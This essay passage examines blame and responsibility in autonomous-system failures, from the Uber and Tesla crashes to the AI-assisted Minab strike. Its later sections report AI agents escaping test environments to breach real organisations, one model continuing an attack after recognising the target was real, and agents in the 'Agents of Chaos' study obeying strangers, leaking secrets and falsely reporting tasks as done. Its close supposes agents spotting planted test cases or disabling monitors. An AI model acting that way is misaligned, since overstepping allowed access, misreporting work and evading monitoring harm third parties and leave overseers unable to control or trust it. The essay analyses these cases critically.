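The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also set Volvo's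 own emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and that an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard. Vasquez's lawyers said she had only been listening to the programme and had been checking work messages on another phone. The board gave her inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

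Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. She knew that her job was to watch the road, and she could have braked, unlike Fischer's John, who could not have saved the drowning child even if he had tried. But other people had met both conditions for blame earlier. In the autumn before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Its managers could watch recordings of their drivers but rarely did. Psychologists had known for 70 years that people who wait for rare events stop noticing them, so managers could have foreseen such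 a failure and guarded against it. The case leaves no obvious responsibility gap, but Vasquez bore all the criminal blame, although she had the least say in how the tests were run.

### A Tesla in Key Largo

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

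In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33% in August 2025. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its third, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled separately. Tesla maintained that the driver alone was at fault and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

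McGee could have kept his eyes on the road, and he knew he should. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much. This describes automation bias, but it is a weak excuse, because looking for a phone while driving at over 60 miles an hour is dangerous in any car.

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads like the one in Key Largo, and the plaintiffs argued that the company had also exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla therefore controlled where drivers could use Autopilot, and had two years' warning that they might rely on it in the wrong places. It had less control over the Key Largo crash itself, because a driver who presses the accelerator takes over part of the driving.

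The jury's percentages divide compensation, so they are not exact measures of how much blame each party deserves. But the verdict shows that a court can hold an inattentive supervisor responsible without excusing the company that designed the supervision. The prosecutors in Arizona had to decide whether a crime had taken place, which is much harder to prove against a company.

### The school in Minab

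The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the same questions on a far larger scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he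 did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

The rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, does not show how long anyone had to review each target. If 100 people had divided the targets among themselves, each could have spent almost two and a half hours per target. Analysts may also have prepared many targets long before the war. Reviewers may have spent a few seconds on some targets and hours on others. Judging them would require knowing how many there were, what they saw, and whether they could delay a strike without permission.

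Amodei's statement that a human decides is therefore compatible with very different degrees of blame. If the person who approved the strike saw an old record that listed the school as a military building, and had no way to check it, they could have refused but didn't know of a reason to. Sparrow's fighter pilot, misled by a wrongly marked icon, is in the same position. Whoever was supposed to keep the records current, or anyone who ignored a warning, might still have met the knowledge condition earlier.

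Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, argue that responsibility for these robots usually remains with commanders, who must take all reasonable measures to prevent war crimes. They think writers have neglected the operators, who work far from the battlefield and see the enemy on a screen. Distance and the speed of decisions can make operators morally detached. Royakkers and Olsthoorn argue that operators can decide responsibly only if they have control over their decisions and are vividly aware of what is at stake. A commander can be blamed for setting a pace that makes this impossible.

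Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say whether the deaths in Minab left a culpability gap. But the deaths have already left a gap in public accountability, because the children's families are owed an explanation and have not received one.

### Breaches that nobody ordered

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task was only to solve security problems inside the test, so they had no harmful order to refuse.

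OpenAI's staff could not stop their agents' attack on Hugging Face because they did not know about it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were the attackers until 20 July.

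But OpenAI had earlier opportunities to act. An employee told Booth (2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) that models under evaluation ran on a system the company did not monitor by default, and that related incidents had been happening for a while. OpenAI missed signs of the activity as early as late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its managers had control over the monitoring all along, and by late May the company had at least some of the knowledge it needed to act.

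OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July for the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Strawson's terms, the absence of malice would remove one ground for resentment but leave open whether OpenAI was careless.

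Two lawsuits now raise that question. LASST, a legal advocacy group, sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group alleges employees or officers caused the breach knowingly or through wilful blindness. If OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later, wilful blindness is the more plausible allegation. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

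In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Boone reports that OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. That reply may help show that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

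OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were instructed to attack a fictional target and were told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, and neither company knew it. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the breaches.

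No one in this case had the relevant knowledge when the harm occurred. But Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, could have revealed the fault sooner. It also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure in the models. If so, the company has less excuse, since people were in charge of the operations.

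Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It thereby accepted active responsibility, and the published account provides some answerability. The words "as if" leave open how much blame Anthropic deserves and how much Irregular shares.

The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised this in all four of its runs but kept attacking. The newest stopped by itself when it concluded that it had broken into a real company. With no human watching, the model's own judgement was the only check that worked, which supports giving machines some moral sensitivity. But the model stopped only after the break-in, and three incidents are too few to show that newer models will reliably stop.

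### Owners who cannot tell what their agents did

Large AI companies have staff who can search thousands of records, but most people who run an agent have no such staff. *Agents of Chaos* tested what can go wrong for them. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a group of agents that had their own email accounts. The paper defines an agent's owner as the person who sets it up, administers it and can withdraw its permissions, and the provider as the organisation that supplies the model.

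Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. Agents could also be vulnerable to someone posing as the owner. One agent, trying to protect a secret, disabled its own email program because it had no tool for deleting emails, and it did not properly check whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Agents also resisted some attempts to misuse them, for example by declining to help forge an email. The study was exploratory, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

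An owner who receives a false report can still shut the agent down but has no reason to. If a stranger persuades the agent to hand over a client's records and the agent reports an ordinary day's work, the owner formally meets the control condition but may not meet the knowledge condition at all. The owner's best chance to prevent this came earlier, when choosing what the agent could access and whose messages it would act on. The researchers deliberately placed no restrictions on their agents' tools. An owner who read the study and then gave an agent with access to a client's records the same unrestricted tools could hardly claim not to know the danger.

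Providers also share responsibility, since they train the model that fails to distinguish its owner from a stranger. But they cannot see which records an owner has connected, and the owner cannot retrain the model.

### Narrower tasks, more time and blame higher up

Those who want to limit machine autonomy can accept all of this evidence and reply that bad supervision is a reason to improve the supervisor's position and to blame the people who made that position so poor. Medsker and Virmani trace an agent's decision to delete a company's live system back to a person who defined its permissions, another who designed its training and another who authorised its use. They think calling the agent "autonomous" hides these choices.

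The reply works well for the four cases. Uber could have kept a second person in the car, Tesla could have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, and the AI developers could have monitored their tests as closely as their products. In Minab, a slower pace might have given someone time to check an old record. Each change would have meant paying more in wages, losing sales or giving up some military advantage, and people well above the supervisor had the power to make it.

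But managers can be fairly blamed only under the same conditions as their staff. A manager may not know that her staff approve everything, and whether that excuses her depends on whether she should have found out. Employers can settle this in advance by testing the supervision as well as the machine. Airport security already uses software that inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans and records how often screeners catch them. The shop could similarly plant a few wrongly rejected claims among the real ones each week. If the employee caught 95% of them, her manager would have good reason to rely on her. If she caught 20%, the manager would know that the employee's approval gave customers little protection, and would be to blame for keeping the arrangement.

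Such tests would also protect the employee, who could use the results to show that she had been given an impossible job. They would be less useful to a company whose agents can tell planted cases from real ones or disable the monitoring that reports the results. All the company's evidence could then suggest that its supervision was working until it failed. If its staff had looked hard for such behavior and found none, blaming someone more senior would be no fairer than blaming the employee.
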